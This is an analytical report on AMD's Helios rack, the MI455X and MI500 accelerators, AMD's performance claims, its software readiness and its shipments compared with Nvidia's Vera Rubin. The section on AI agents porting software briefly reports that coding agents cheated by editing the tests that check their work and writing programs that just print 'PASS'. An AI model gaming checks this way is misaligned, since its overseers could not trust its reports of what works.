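At CES, Su promised that the MI455X would deliver up to ten times the performance of the MI355X, but AMD gave no details for that figure. In July 2026, AMD claimed up to 34 times the MI355X's token throughput, based partly on measurements, and estimated up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin. How much of this speed customers get depends largely on software, and the MI455X's software was still incomplete when Helios launched.

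### What the footnotes say

According to Rev, Su made the tenfold claim on stage for "a wide range of models and workloads". She had just compared the MI355X with its predecessor by inference throughput, so she probably meant the same measure. AMD left the claim out of its press release that day, so the claim has no footnote.

The July claims do have footnotes, in the keynote slides that AMD (2026) published.

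| Claim | Model | Format | Accelerators | Response speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10× the performance of the MI355X | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Up to 34× the tokens of the MI355X | DeepSeek V4 Flash | FP4 | Not stated | "High, medium and low", no figures | Measurements and calculations |
| Up to 18× lower cost per token than the MI355X | DeepSeek V4 Flash | FP4 | Not stated | Same | Calculation from cloud prices |
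| 10–15% more tokens per accelerator than Vera Rubin | Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated | Rack of 72 | Same | Modeling |
| Up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin | Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated | Rack of 72 | All three combined | Estimate with projected prices |

The slides show gains of 4, 15 and 34 times over the MI355X without giving the response speed for each. In its press release, AMD gave only the 34-fold gain and dropped the words "up to". The 18-fold drop in cost suggests that AMD assumed an hourly price for the MI455X about 1.9 times that of the MI355X, if that drop and the 34-fold gain refer to the same response speed.

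AMD compared Helios with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 without measuring either rack. It modeled Helios and used Nvidia's own modeled figures for the NVL72, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. In this comparison, Helios was 15%, 12% and 10% ahead at the three response speeds. AMD (2026) states this lead as a fact in its Helios launch post and mentions the modeling only in a footnote.

A lead of 10% to 15% becomes 30% more tokens per dollar only if an hour on a Helios accelerator costs about 12% to 15% less than an hour on a Rubin. More than half of the advantage comes from prices that AMD projected, so a customer with a different quote will get a different result. Share rebates would lower the price further for a few of AMD's largest customers. Nvidia cut Rubin's bandwidth in October, after the model was made, which may have improved AMD's position.

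### Where a 34-fold gain could come from

The chip itself is roughly three to four times as fast as the MI355X. It has four times the peak FP4 rate and 2.9 times the memory bandwidth. AMD also published some tests of single operations:

| Operation | Measured on the MI455X | Share of the maximum | AMD's stated gain over the MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 matrix multiplication | 20 petaflops | 50% | 3.3× |
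| Reading memory while generating text | 20 TB/s | 86% | 3.8× |
| Scale-up network, per accelerator | 3.2 TB/s | 89% | 3.5× |
| Scale-out network, per NIC | 190 GB/s | 95% | 2× |

Memory and networking came close to their peak speeds, but arithmetic reached only half of its peak. No chip sustains its peak in real work, and AMD's programmers will probably raise the arithmetic speed. For now, a buyer who plans around 40 petaflops would get much less than expected.

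The smaller number format, FP4, probably contributes little to the 34-fold gain, because the MI355X can also run it. If AMD ran the MI355X in FP8, the format could account for a factor of up to two. It is unclear whether "FP4 serving" in the footnote applies to both chips.

The choice of response speed may explain part of the gap between the chip's factor of four and the claimed 34. An operator can serve more users at once by making each wait longer, so a throughput comparison has to fix how many tokens per second each user gets. Suppose an old accelerator takes 8 milliseconds, plus 0.1 milliseconds per user, to produce one token for every user, and a new one does everything four times as fast.

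| Tokens per second for each user | Users on the old accelerator | Users on the new one | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420 | 1,920 | 4.6× |
| 50 | 120 | 720 | 6× |
| 100 | 20 | 320 | 16× |
| 125 | 0 | 240 | No limit |

The gain can grow without limit as the response speed approaches the old accelerator's maximum. AMD's figures of 4, 15 and 34 fit this pattern, so the 34 may apply to response speeds that the MI355X can barely reach.

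The larger scale-up network helps in a similar way. When 72 accelerators rather than eight share one copy of a model, each reads fewer parameters per token, which shortens the fixed part of each step. But AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) says that large scale-up networks help most at low response speeds, where operators can group many users together. It is therefore not possible to tell from what AMD has published how much of the 34 comes from the chip and how much from the network. Testing eight MI455X accelerators against eight MI355X accelerators at the same response speed would do much to separate the two.

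### Splitting the work over many machines

A language model handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. It can process thousands of tokens at once, so the main limit is arithmetic speed. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the main limit is memory bandwidth. If the same machine does both, a long new prompt can delay other users' answers.

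Operators avoid this by running the two phases on separate machines. One group reads prompts and sends the resulting working data to another group, which writes the answers. Shan and colleagues estimate that an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1 produces about 290 megabytes of this data. One Vulcano NIC could send that in about 3 milliseconds at full speed. Operators can also size each group separately, for example by adding machines to read prompts when users submit long documents.

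A second technique, wide expert parallelism, spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many accelerators. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts to choose from. Spreading them over 64 accelerators instead of eight cuts the number each accelerator holds from 32 to four, which leaves more memory for conversations. The accelerators can then serve more users at once, so a chip produces more tokens each time it reads an expert's parameters. Nvidia reported up to 2.28 times as much output per accelerator when it spread a DeepSeek model over 16 or 32 accelerators rather than four or eight. Helios can do this within one rack, which is one of the main reasons to buy it.

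Large operators want to use both techniques together, along with FP4 and several smaller optimizations. Combining them is harder than getting each to work alone. The machines that generate answers may divide the model differently from those that process prompts, so the software has to rearrange the working data when it arrives. Each accelerator also has to send its tokens to the right experts in the right number format. If one program sends data in a form that another isn't written to handle, the model may crash or produce nonsense.

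AMD was late to this kind of inference. Shan and colleagues say that open software for Nvidia's chips has offered the combination since early 2024, while AMD's first public instructions for it appeared in January 2026.

AMD also wants to split the two phases more radically by pairing Helios with machines from Cerebras, whose processor takes up an entire silicon wafer. The wafer has only 44 gigabytes of memory, but it reads that memory at 21,000 terabytes per second, about 900 times the bandwidth of an MI455X. Helios would process the prompts, and the Cerebras machines would generate the answers. AMD and Cerebras claim up to five times as many tokens per kilowatt as with Cerebras machines alone, a figure that also comes from modeling.

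### The state of AMD's software in July 2026

ROCm, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, includes compilers and libraries of kernels, which are small programs for single operations such as multiplying two matrices. Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang call these kernels, group users' requests and manage memory. Most operators prefer these widely used open programs to software that runs on only one company's chips.

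Better software can speed up a chip as much as a new hardware generation does. AMD ran three models on the same eight MI355X accelerators and found that inference was, on average, 3.3 times as fast with a preview of its newer software as with ROCm 7.0. Training was 2.4 times as fast on another set of models.

SemiAnalysis tracks this progress with InferenceX, an open benchmark that measures throughput at different response speeds and repeats the tests as software changes. According to SemiAnalysis, an MI355X produced 20 tokens per second when it first ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2,256 tokens per second 26 days later. Each user's speed rose from 2.4 to 9.4 tokens per second. Throughput rose more than a hundredfold mostly because the first version was so poor, but AMD fixed it in weeks. With DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model, AMD had needed many months to approach Nvidia's results on distributed inference.

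Shan and colleagues once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia. By July they thought it had a great chance of succeeding if it solved its production problems with Helios and gave its programmers enough machines. They still found that AMD's optimizations often failed when used together, sometimes without a visible error.

Until AMD fixed a bug in March 2026, for example, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, when AMD's software both split the two phases and divided the users among the accelerators for part of the calculation. When the software only split the phases, the model scored above 95%. Another bug made an FP4 kernel use a block of memory before filling it with valid data, so the model wrote fluent but wrong answers and scored zero. AMD fixed that bug in June.

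One related fault remained open in July. When the system handled exactly 64 requests at a time, the GSM8K score fell to about 80%, compared with about 94% at other loads. AMD attributed the drop to rare rounding problems in the kernels that convert numbers to smaller formats, and declined to prioritize a fix. That choice is questionable because an operator can't easily keep a busy service from reaching that load, and users can't tell that the answers have become worse.

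The MI455X was much further behind, partly because its different instruction set requires new kernels. Shan and colleagues examined the public code for each major program:

| Software | Purpose | Support for the MI455X in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Building and running models | Basic code in place, but it needed an unreleased version of ROCm and had no automatic tests on the chip |
| SGLang | Serving models | A daily version that nobody tested on the chip, with instructions for single servers only |
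| vLLM | Serving models | Four models, on a simulator and early chips, with unstable results |
| ATOM | AMD's own serving program | Could move working data between machines but couldn't spread experts widely |

None of these programs could spread a model's experts across many MI455X accelerators. A customer relying on public software could therefore run a model on one compute tray but couldn't use the technique that benefits most from the rack. This matters less to the largest buyers, who write much of their own software.

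AMD was more optimistic. Two days before the SemiAnalysis article, AMD said in its launch release that PyTorch, Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang were already enabled on the MI455X and getting great results. In the keynote slides, Simon Mo of Inferact, which develops vLLM, said vLLM was working well on Helios. Jana van Greunen of Meta said more cautiously that PyTorch's core tests ran successfully and that full support was on track.

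These statements and SemiAnalysis's findings can both be true, because a program can run well on a few accelerators before it can use 72 together. AMD doesn't seem to have publicly answered the article's other criticisms.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said the MI455X's memory could handle three times as many simultaneous users. That is plausible if a model takes up about 216 gigabytes on each accelerator, because that would leave 72 gigabytes for users' conversations on the MI355X and three times as much, 216 gigabytes, on the MI455X.

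### Too few test machines

According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's engineers complained most often about a lack of stable accelerator clusters for developing and testing software. AMD had wanted vLLM to have at least 90% as many blocking tests for AMD's chips as for Nvidia's by the July event. A change must pass the blocking tests before developers can add it to the program, so the tests catch bugs before customers see them. AMD's managers then moved machines away from the vLLM team, and the company missed the goal.

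AMD also missed its July target for daily tests of vLLM and SGLang on the MI455X. The new target was October, though AMD hoped to start earlier. The relevant project had no tests of AMD's network cards with Kubernetes, the software most operators use to manage their clusters.

AMD expected to add 2,000 MI355X accelerators for internal use in July and 6,000 MI325X and MI355X accelerators later in the year. Shan and colleagues said this would still leave AMD with less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity. AMD is partly responsible for the shortage, since it makes the chips its engineers lack. It can't sell the accelerators it keeps, but better software would make the others worth more.

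Staffing was thin in places, too. Five or six engineers wrote most of MoRI, the library that moves data between accelerators in AMD's distributed inference. Their plans for the second half of 2026 included support for the whole Helios rack.

### AI agents that port software

Nvidia's strongest advantage has long been the years of work programmers put into CUDA. AI coding agents weaken that advantage because they can do much of the work of moving programs to another chip. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD hardware. Anthropic and AMD have since agreed to use Claude to develop ROCm and tune programs for Instinct chips.

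AMD's ROCm.ai, which it planned to release in August 2026, gives agents such as Claude, Codex and Cursor information and tools for programming AMD's chips. One part of it, Hyperloom, runs a model, finds the slowest kernels and has agents rewrite them. It keeps a new kernel only if the whole model runs faster. In one case this made a model on the MI355X almost 22% faster.

The agents sometimes cheat, which makes their results hard to trust. AMD had to stop them from editing the tests that check their work, and built a detector for programs that simply print "PASS". It also had to fix its own tool, which sometimes timed the old kernel instead of the agent's new one.

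SemiAnalysis has used agents in the same way. Its team of two or three engineers found and fixed faults in the serving software on the day new models came out, which it says would have been impossible a few months earlier. Shan and colleagues think agents should help AMD more than Nvidia, because AMD has fewer engineers and most of its kernels are open for agents to read. But every agent needs accelerators to test its code, and one engineer can run dozens of agents at once, so agents make AMD's shortage of test machines worse.

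### Measured results since July

InferenceX now includes AgentX, a test that replays about three months of SemiAnalysis's coding-agent sessions. The median request has 140,000 tokens of input and 396 of output. AMD's comparison with Vera Rubin used four input tokens for every output token, so it provides little evidence about performance on coding-agent work.

The MI355X has had mixed results in AgentX. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar until August 21, when new work on vLLM changed the comparison. With GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, it beat Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack on performance per dollar at some response speeds. But at 150 tokens per second for each user, Nvidia's chips were up to five times cheaper per token with GLM 5.3. SemiAnalysis wrote that even free AMD chips wouldn't close that gap, presumably because operators also pay for power and buildings.

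These rankings depend a lot on who has recently worked on which model. Nvidia's older Hopper chips do badly with Kimi K3 partly because nobody has written suitable kernels for them, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* explains.

The other main benchmark is MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons. Companies submit their own results under common rules. But The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the April inference results only partly comparable because the chipmakers chose different models and system sizes. In June, AMD (2026) reported its first training results on more than one server and its first use of FP4 for training in MLPerf.

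The next inference results came out on September 16. According to *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026), they included an AMD system with 512 MI355X accelerators and, for the first time, Vera Rubin. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* (2026) also mentions a new GPU. It was probably not the MI455X, because that chip's first appearance would have been bigger news than a large system of older chips.

In late November, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reported a measured result of 21,333 tokens per second for the MI455X, running DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf's Offline test. This is up to 30% more than Vera Rubin's published result, which would put Rubin at about 16,400. The numbers come from AMD, and the November date suggests that they weren't part of the September round. Hart also gives 30% as AMD's advantage per dollar, but a chip that is both 30% faster and cheaper should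 have a larger advantage.

Even if the result is right, it shows the MI455X under favorable conditions. In the Offline test, all requests are available from the start and no user is waiting for an answer, so the system can process them in the most efficient order and groups. A chatbot or coding agent has to respond quickly, so it will get fewer tokens per second from the same hardware.

As of early December 2026, it seems that no customer has published speeds for Helios and no outside test of a full rack is public. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, AMD has promised to submit a 72-accelerator MI455X system to InferenceX before the end of the year, and Nvidia has promised to submit Vera Rubin. Those tests would be the first to compare the two racks at the same response speeds.

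## Did Helios arrive on time, and was Nvidia earlier?

Helios launched and reached its first customers on the dates AMD had given, but AMD hasn't shown that it was building racks in high volume by the end of 2026. Nvidia's Vera Rubin reached customers one or two months earlier and in much larger numbers.

At CES, Su said Helios was "exactly on track" to launch later that year. Two months earlier, AMD had set a target of the third quarter of 2026. AMD didn't say either time how many racks it would deliver, and the word "shipments" is vague. Killian notes in *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch* that chipmakers use it for anything from early test chips to deliveries large enough to affect revenue.

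With a product like Helios, AMD first sends samples to customers for testing. Factories then start making the final version, and finished racks ship. Customers install the racks and eventually use large numbers of them for everyday work. Months can pass between these stages, so two people can agree on most of the dates and still disagree about whether Helios is late.

### The dispute in February

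In February 2026, SemiAnalysis predicted that AMD would make engineering samples and small volumes of the Helios rack in the second half of 2026, but that manufacturing delays would hold up mass production. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*, SemiAnalysis expected mass production and the first "production tokens" (presumably output for real users rather than tests) only by the second quarter of 2027.

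Anush Elangovan, an AMD vice president in charge of software development, called this "BS" and wrote that the MI455X was on target to ship in the second half of 2026. As Killian points out, SemiAnalysis also expected some production in that period. The disagreement was about mass production, which Elangovan didn't mention.

Forrest Norrod, the head of AMD's data-center business, told investors on a call that AMD was "highly confident" of reaching high-volume production of Helios by the end of 2026, The Next Platform reported. He also denied a rumor that the rack had a serious heat problem, but that didn't address the manufacturing problems behind SemiAnalysis's forecast.

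The Next Platform found the forecast puzzling because AMD had published its results on February 3 without mentioning a delay, and concealing a long one from investors could have broken US securities law. This is a good reason to think AMD's managers didn't expect a long delay then, but they may have discovered a problem later or known of one they thought they could solve in time.

AMD also had a reason to be confident, because it began testing before the chips existed. Its engineers put hot plates in the trays to imitate the heat of the CPUs and accelerators. They planned to test every component, then the assembled racks and the shipping process. Doug Huang, a co-founder of ZT Systems who now leads AMD's platform engineering, said AMD did much of this work in parallel to save time. Such tests find heat and mechanical problems early, but they are less useful for finding faults that appear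 only once a factory is building hundreds of racks.

UALink probably wasn't to blame for any delay, because AMD had chosen Ethernet switches for the first Helios racks and didn't have to wait for UALink ones. Tom's Hardware had raised the possibility because Astera Labs, which makes connectivity chips, expected systems with native UALink to ramp up only in 2027.

### What AMD delivered in 2026

AMD sent samples to customers in the spring. At the launch on July 23, Su said Helios was "in full production" and that shipments would start at the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). Sachin Katti, who leads computing strategy at OpenAI, expected to deploy Helios "at massive scale" from around the end of the year and to deploy it faster through 2027. AMD was to begin deliveries to Anthropic under their main agreement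 in the first half of 2027.

On November 3, Su said AMD had started shipping the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. Kovar reported that she also said Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online and were running their latest models on them. *AMD expands server CPU ambitions as Helios moves its AI business* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that AMD's call also covered the first revenue shipments of complete Helios systems. AMD therefore seems to have met its original third-quarter target.

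Su said "in volume" about the accelerators and "first" about the racks. A shipped accelerator may still have to go through rack assembly and testing before a customer can use it, so AMD could have shipped many more chips than are running.

It is also unclear how much of the early work was for real users. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the results, cites Reuters as saying that Meta was testing early systems. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Meta had said in late October that its first racks were up and running. (The article calls them "Helion" racks, the name of AMD's CPU-only design, but the context suggests Helios.) These accounts don't conflict, since running the latest models is a normal way to test a new rack.

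Su expected customers to install many more racks in the fourth quarter, when server makers such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo would begin to ship. On December 2, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* (2026) still described HPE as "slated to ship". HPE's first Helios order, from the cloud provider Vultr, is worth $1.2 billion. At the estimated price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, that would pay for at most 220 to 240 racks, because the order also includes networking equipment and software. HPE hasn't said when it will deliver the racks.

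The table compares the main statements with what was publicly known in early December 2026.

| Statement | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Su, January: on track to launch later in 2026 | Launch | Met in July |
| Elangovan, February: MI455X shipments in the second half of 2026 | Shipment of chips | Met in the third quarter |
| Norrod, February: Helios in high volume in the second half of 2026 | Production at scale | Unknown, since AMD gives no number of racks |
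| SemiAnalysis, February: only samples and small volumes in 2026 | Early production | Too low for chips, possibly right for racks |
| SemiAnalysis, February: first production use by the second quarter of 2027 | Everyday use | Probably too late, as five customers had racks running by November |
| SemiAnalysis, February: mass production by the second quarter of 2027 | Production at scale | Still possible |
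| Su, July: Helios shipments from the end of the third quarter | Shipment of racks | Met |
| Katti, July: massive scale from around the end of 2026 | Use at scale | No figures |

SemiAnalysis was probably too pessimistic about when Helios would first be used, perhaps by half a year, but it may still have been right about mass production. A few hundred racks in late 2026, followed by thousands in 2027, would fit its forecast better than Norrod's.

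### Why the racks were slow to build

Two days after the launch, Shan and colleagues reported that AMD was producing Helios racks slowly. They blamed the flyover cables in the trays, the retimers, and reliability problems with the backplane (the copper cabling that links the trays). They based this on supply-chain checks, which outsiders can't verify, and on an analysis of the design.

The design does make such trouble likely, because the backplane alone has 10,368 pairs of wires. If each pair had a one-in-100,000 chance of being faulty when a rack leaves the assembly line, about 10% of racks would have at least one bad pair. With a chance of one in 10,000, about 65% would. These odds are only illustrative, but they show that a small drop in cable quality can mean that most racks need repair. Technicians then have to find the fault, fix it and repeat the tests while about $5 million of equipment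 sits idle.

Nvidia's record also supports this explanation. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that after Nvidia removed the flyover cables from its compute trays, the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor, Grace Blackwell, had needed. The new trays probably account for only part of this improvement, since Nvidia and its customers also had more experience with racks by then. AMD has less of this experience because it is building its first rack.

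AMD doesn't seem to have answered the claim about backplane reliability directly. It defends retimers and flyover cables as good for reliability, and in November Su said customers had brought their first racks online "quickly". But those racks had already passed the factory's tests, so this doesn't show how many others failed or how long repairs took. A slow start to production is likely on this evidence, but its severity is unknown.

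### What AMD's revenue shows

AMD's revenue reached $13.4 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from a year earlier. Data-center revenue rose 97% over the same period, to $8.5 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Data centers accounted for almost all of the $1.8 billion increase in total revenue from the second quarter.

AMD doesn't report Helios revenue separately, so the rack's contribution can't be determined from these figures. The data-center total includes EPYC processors, whose sales more than doubled, and older accelerators such as the MI355X. AMD attributed the growth to both EPYC and its new accelerators.

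The fourth-quarter forecast is better evidence of a ramp. AMD expects revenue of about $17 billion, 27% more than in the third quarter and 66% more than a year earlier. Su linked the faster growth to rising production of Helios and Venice. If the whole $3.6 billion increase over the third quarter came from Helios, at $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, that would be roughly 660 to 725 additional racks.

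The real number could be lower, because Venice probably accounts for some of the increase. It could also be higher, because other companies build the racks and supply many of the parts, so AMD may receive only part of each rack's price, and the same revenue would then mean more racks. The estimate is useful mainly as a sign that AMD was planning for hundreds of racks in the quarter, and perhaps a thousand or more.

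AMD also expects its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 56% to about 55%. A shift toward Helios could explain this, because a rack contains many parts that AMD doesn't make. More expensive memory could also lower the margin.

AMD expects data centers to provide more than 80% of its revenue in 2027 and server revenue to double that year, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026). It also expects its AI business to grow faster than it previously forecast. According to 박, Su predicted that total revenue would rise by more than 80%.

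The forecast requires real growth in data-center revenue, although much of it could come from CPUs. AMD expects a weaker PC market, which could raise the data-center share by itself. But even if AMD's other businesses shrank by 10% from their third-quarter level, data-center revenue would have to reach about $70 billion in 2027, twice the third quarter's annualized rate, to make up 80% of the total.

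On the November call, an analyst asked about roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems planned for 2027. At 225 to 245 kilowatts each, that is enough power for 12,000 to 13,000 Helios racks, or about 240 a week. The number would be lower if the 3 gigawatts include cooling and other equipment. Su said AMD knows which data centers the accelerators will go to and has planned the power and buildings with its customers. Wheatley reports that AMD has also secured memory, packaging and other components. These preparations make the plan more credible, but the factories still have to build and test racks much faster than AMD has so far shown they can.

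### When Vera Rubin shipped

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in early January 2026 that Vera Rubin was in production. On August 26, chief financial officer Colette Kress said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that production shipments had begun earlier that month, about seven months after Huang's statement. In a press release that day, Nvidia described the platform as "now in full production".

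Comparing Huang's announcement with Su's would exaggerate Nvidia's lead. Huang was probably talking about the chips, which take months to manufacture, package and build into racks. When Su announced full production in July, AMD was only about two months from its first shipments.

Vera Rubin arrived later than some investors had hoped. In February, the investment bank Evercore passed on a rumor of shipments by the end of June, which it considered three to six months ahead of schedule. That implies a schedule of the second half of the year, which Nvidia met. Shan and colleagues say memory makers' trouble with faster HBM4 delayed Rubin's output.

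The business news site Verdict reported that Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius by late August. On November 17, Nvidia announced that the NVL72 had shipped. It also reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of that (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). This was almost 19% of data-center revenue, close to the 20% Kress had forecast in August.

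Nvidia called this the fastest ramp in its history but didn't publish the number of racks or their average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). At the $9.1 million that Bernstein estimated for an NVL72, $20 billion would pay for about 2,200 racks, or 158,000 accelerators. This is only a rough guide, because some of the money may have come from other Vera Rubin products and the actual price may differ. Even so, Nvidia was clearly delivering on a scale that AMD hadn't reached. AMD expects less revenue from all its products in the fourth quarter than Nvidia received from Vera Rubin alone in the quarter it began to ship.

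### How far behind is AMD?

AMD's lag ranges from nothing to about two years, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Nvidia | AMD | AMD's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product generation with a 72-accelerator rack | 2024 | 2026 | About two years |
| Announcement that the current rack is in production | January 2026 | July 2026 | Six months, but for different stages |
| First production shipments of the current rack | August 2026 | Probably September 2026 | One or two months |
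| First reports of racks running at customers | Late August 2026 | Late October 2026 | About two months |
| $20 billion in quarterly revenue from the current generation | Quarter to October 25, 2026 | Not in 2026 | At least five months |
| Next generation | Rubin Ultra, 2027 | MI500, 2027 | None planned |

First shipments are the fairest basis for comparing the two launches, and by that measure AMD was close behind Nvidia, a good result for a company that had never made such a rack. Revenue matters more for the balance between the companies because it depends on how many systems customers receive. AMD's lag in revenue is probably much longer than the five-month minimum, since to catch up Helios would have to bring in more in one quarter than all of AMD expects to bring in during the fourth quarter of 2026.

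Both companies plan a new generation every year. Nvidia has scheduled Rubin Ultra for 2027 and its successor, Feynman, for 2028, according to Kerravala. AMD plans to release the MI500 in 2027, so the chip will compete with Rubin Ultra, and comparing it with the 2026 Rubin would favor AMD. Neither company has given a release month for its 2027 chip. If AMD releases the MI500 a year after Helios, it will arrive in the second half of 2027.

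The MI500 could be harder to deliver on time than Helios. Shan and colleagues expect it to connect 256 accelerators across three racks, so AMD would have to introduce another new system design while still increasing production of Helios. Nvidia's schedule also has risks, because Huang resigned in November 2026 and Kress became interim chief executive. She said the roadmap hadn't changed and that supply agreements extend through the end of the decade. Kerravala thinks Nvidia can carry out its existing plans without Huang, but says it's unclear who will decide what comes after them.

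A delay of a few months harms AMD less than it would if chips were plentiful. Nvidia expects to be short of supply until at least the end of January 2028, so a customer tired of waiting for Helios can't necessarily get Vera Rubin instead. AMD's larger risk is that it can't build racks quickly enough to take advantage of Nvidia's shortage, especially since both companies need HBM4 from the same few memory makers.

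## What does the 1,000-fold claim for the MI500 mean?

AMD claims the MI500 will have up to 1,000 times the AI performance of the MI300X, but it is comparing a whole rack of MI500s with a single board of eight MI300Xs. If the rack has 256 accelerators, as SemiAnalysis reported, each MI500 would be about 31 times as fast as an MI300X. Part of that gain would come from smaller number formats.

### What AMD said at CES

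AMD said the MI500 would launch in 2027 with the CDNA 6 architecture, a 2-nanometer manufacturing process and HBM4E memory, a faster version of HBM4. The MI455X's compute dies already use a 2-nanometer process, so smaller transistors will probably contribute little to the MI500's performance gain. HBM4E was still at an early stage in July 2026. Günsch reports in *AMD Instinct und Helios* that Samsung and SK Hynix had begun sending out samples only weeks before.

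On stage, Su promised a "1000 times increase in AI performance" over four years. Tom's Hardware's *AMD unwraps Instinct MI500 boasting 1,000X more performance versus MI300X* reported this as a comparison between two chips, but noted that AMD had not defined it exactly. In a footnote to its press release, AMD partly defines the figure as a December 2025 projection of peak theoretical performance that compares an MI500 "AI Rack" with an "MI300X platform".

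The MI300X Platform is an AMD board with eight MI300X accelerators and 1.5 terabytes of memory. Its data sheet lists a peak of 20.9 petaflops in FP8 or 10.5 in FP16, eight times the 2.61 and 1.31 petaflops that AMD lists for a single MI300X.

Other readings of the footnote don't work. If AMD was comparing one chip with one chip, each MI500 would need to reach 2.6 exaflops, or 1,000 times the FP8 baseline, which is nearly as much as an entire Helios rack. Tom's Hardware reported that in June 2025 AMD had put its top MI400 chip at only ten times the MI300X, so the MI500 would have to be 100 times as fast as that chip, in one generation. If AMD was comparing a rack with one MI300X, Helios would already be about 1,100 times as fast, and AMD would have had no reason to save the claim for 2027.

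### How fast each MI500 would have to be

AMD doesn't name the number formats in the footnote, so the target for the MI500 rack could be 20.9 exaflops, which is 1,000 times the platform's FP8 performance, or 10.5 exaflops, which is 1,000 times its FP16 performance. A Helios rack, at 2.9 exaflops in FP4, is already 139 times as fast as the platform in FP8 and 277 times as fast as it is in FP16. The MI500 rack would therefore have to be 7.2 times as fast as Helios to meet the FP8-based target, or 3.6 times as fast to meet the FP16-based one.

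The speed each MI500 needs depends on how many are in the rack. The table compares that speed with the MI455X's peak of 40.3 petaflops.

| Accelerators in the MI500 rack | Needed from each, FP8 baseline | Relative to the MI455X | Needed from each, FP16 baseline | Relative to the MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72, as in Helios | 291 petaflops | 7.2× | 145 petaflops | 3.6× |
| 128 | 163 petaflops | 4.1× | 82 petaflops | 2.0× |
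| 256 | 82 petaflops | 2.0× | 41 petaflops | 1.0× |

With 256 accelerators in a rack, AMD could meet its target under the FP16 baseline with a chip barely faster than the MI455X. Under the FP8 baseline, the chip would have to be twice as fast, which is ambitious but plausible. A rack of 72 looks much less likely. AMD raised FP4 speed fourfold between the MI355X and the MI455X, and it would need almost as large a jump under the FP16 baseline, or a much larger one under FP8, without a major change of manufacturing process.

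AMD supplied the factor of 1,000, the MI300X platform's specifications and the MI455X's peak. The number 256 comes from a SemiAnalysis report. The remaining inputs are assumptions that AMD used FP4 for the MI500 and FP8 or FP16 for the MI300X, and that it compared dense peaks. If AMD used a sparse peak for the MI500 but a dense one for the MI300X, the MI500 might need only half the dense speed in the table.

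Readers on the AnandTech forum reached similar conclusions in *CDNA 6 / Instinct MI500 series thread* (2026). One used the FP16 baseline, doubled the number of accelerators in Helios to 144 and assumed each would be 1.75 times as fast, which also gives about 10.5 exaflops. The poster suggested that AMD could reach that speed with three or four base dies per chip instead of two. That is a guess, but it would fit how AMD builds the MI455X.

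Whether an MI500 system would be faster than Nvidia's planned system of 144 Rubin Ultra accelerators depends on the choice of baseline. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *AMD preps Mega Pod with 256 Instinct MI500 AI GPUs, Verano CPUs* gave 14.4 exaflops in FP4 for Nvidia's system. An MI500 system would be 45% faster if it reached 20.9 exaflops and 27% slower if it reached 10.5.

### The reported system of 256 accelerators

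The same article, citing SemiAnalysis, describes an MI500 system that occupies three linked racks. Each of the two outer racks holds 32 compute trays, each with four MI500 accelerators and one Verano CPU, the same ratio as in Helios. The middle rack has 18 trays of UALink switches. The compute trays and switches are liquid-cooled. Tom's Hardware warned that these were early plans, but in July 2026 SemiAnalysis still expected the system to have 256 accelerators.

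The reported numbers are consistent with each other and describe a system that could work. If AMD keeps 72 lanes per accelerator for the scale-up network, as in Helios, the system has 18,432 lanes, which would exactly fill 36 switch chips with 512 lanes each. With two chips per tray, also as in Helios, that makes 18 trays. Each accelerator could run two lanes to every switch, so any accelerator could still reach any other through a single switch. AMD may choose different switches or lane counts.

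Calling three cabinets one rack stretches the term, however. If AMD meant one physical cabinet in its footnote, the fair comparison uses the 128 accelerators in one outer cabinet, and each MI500 would have to be two or four times as fast as an MI455X. AMD more likely counts everything on one scale-up network as a single rack, since the outer cabinets depend on the switches in the middle one.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

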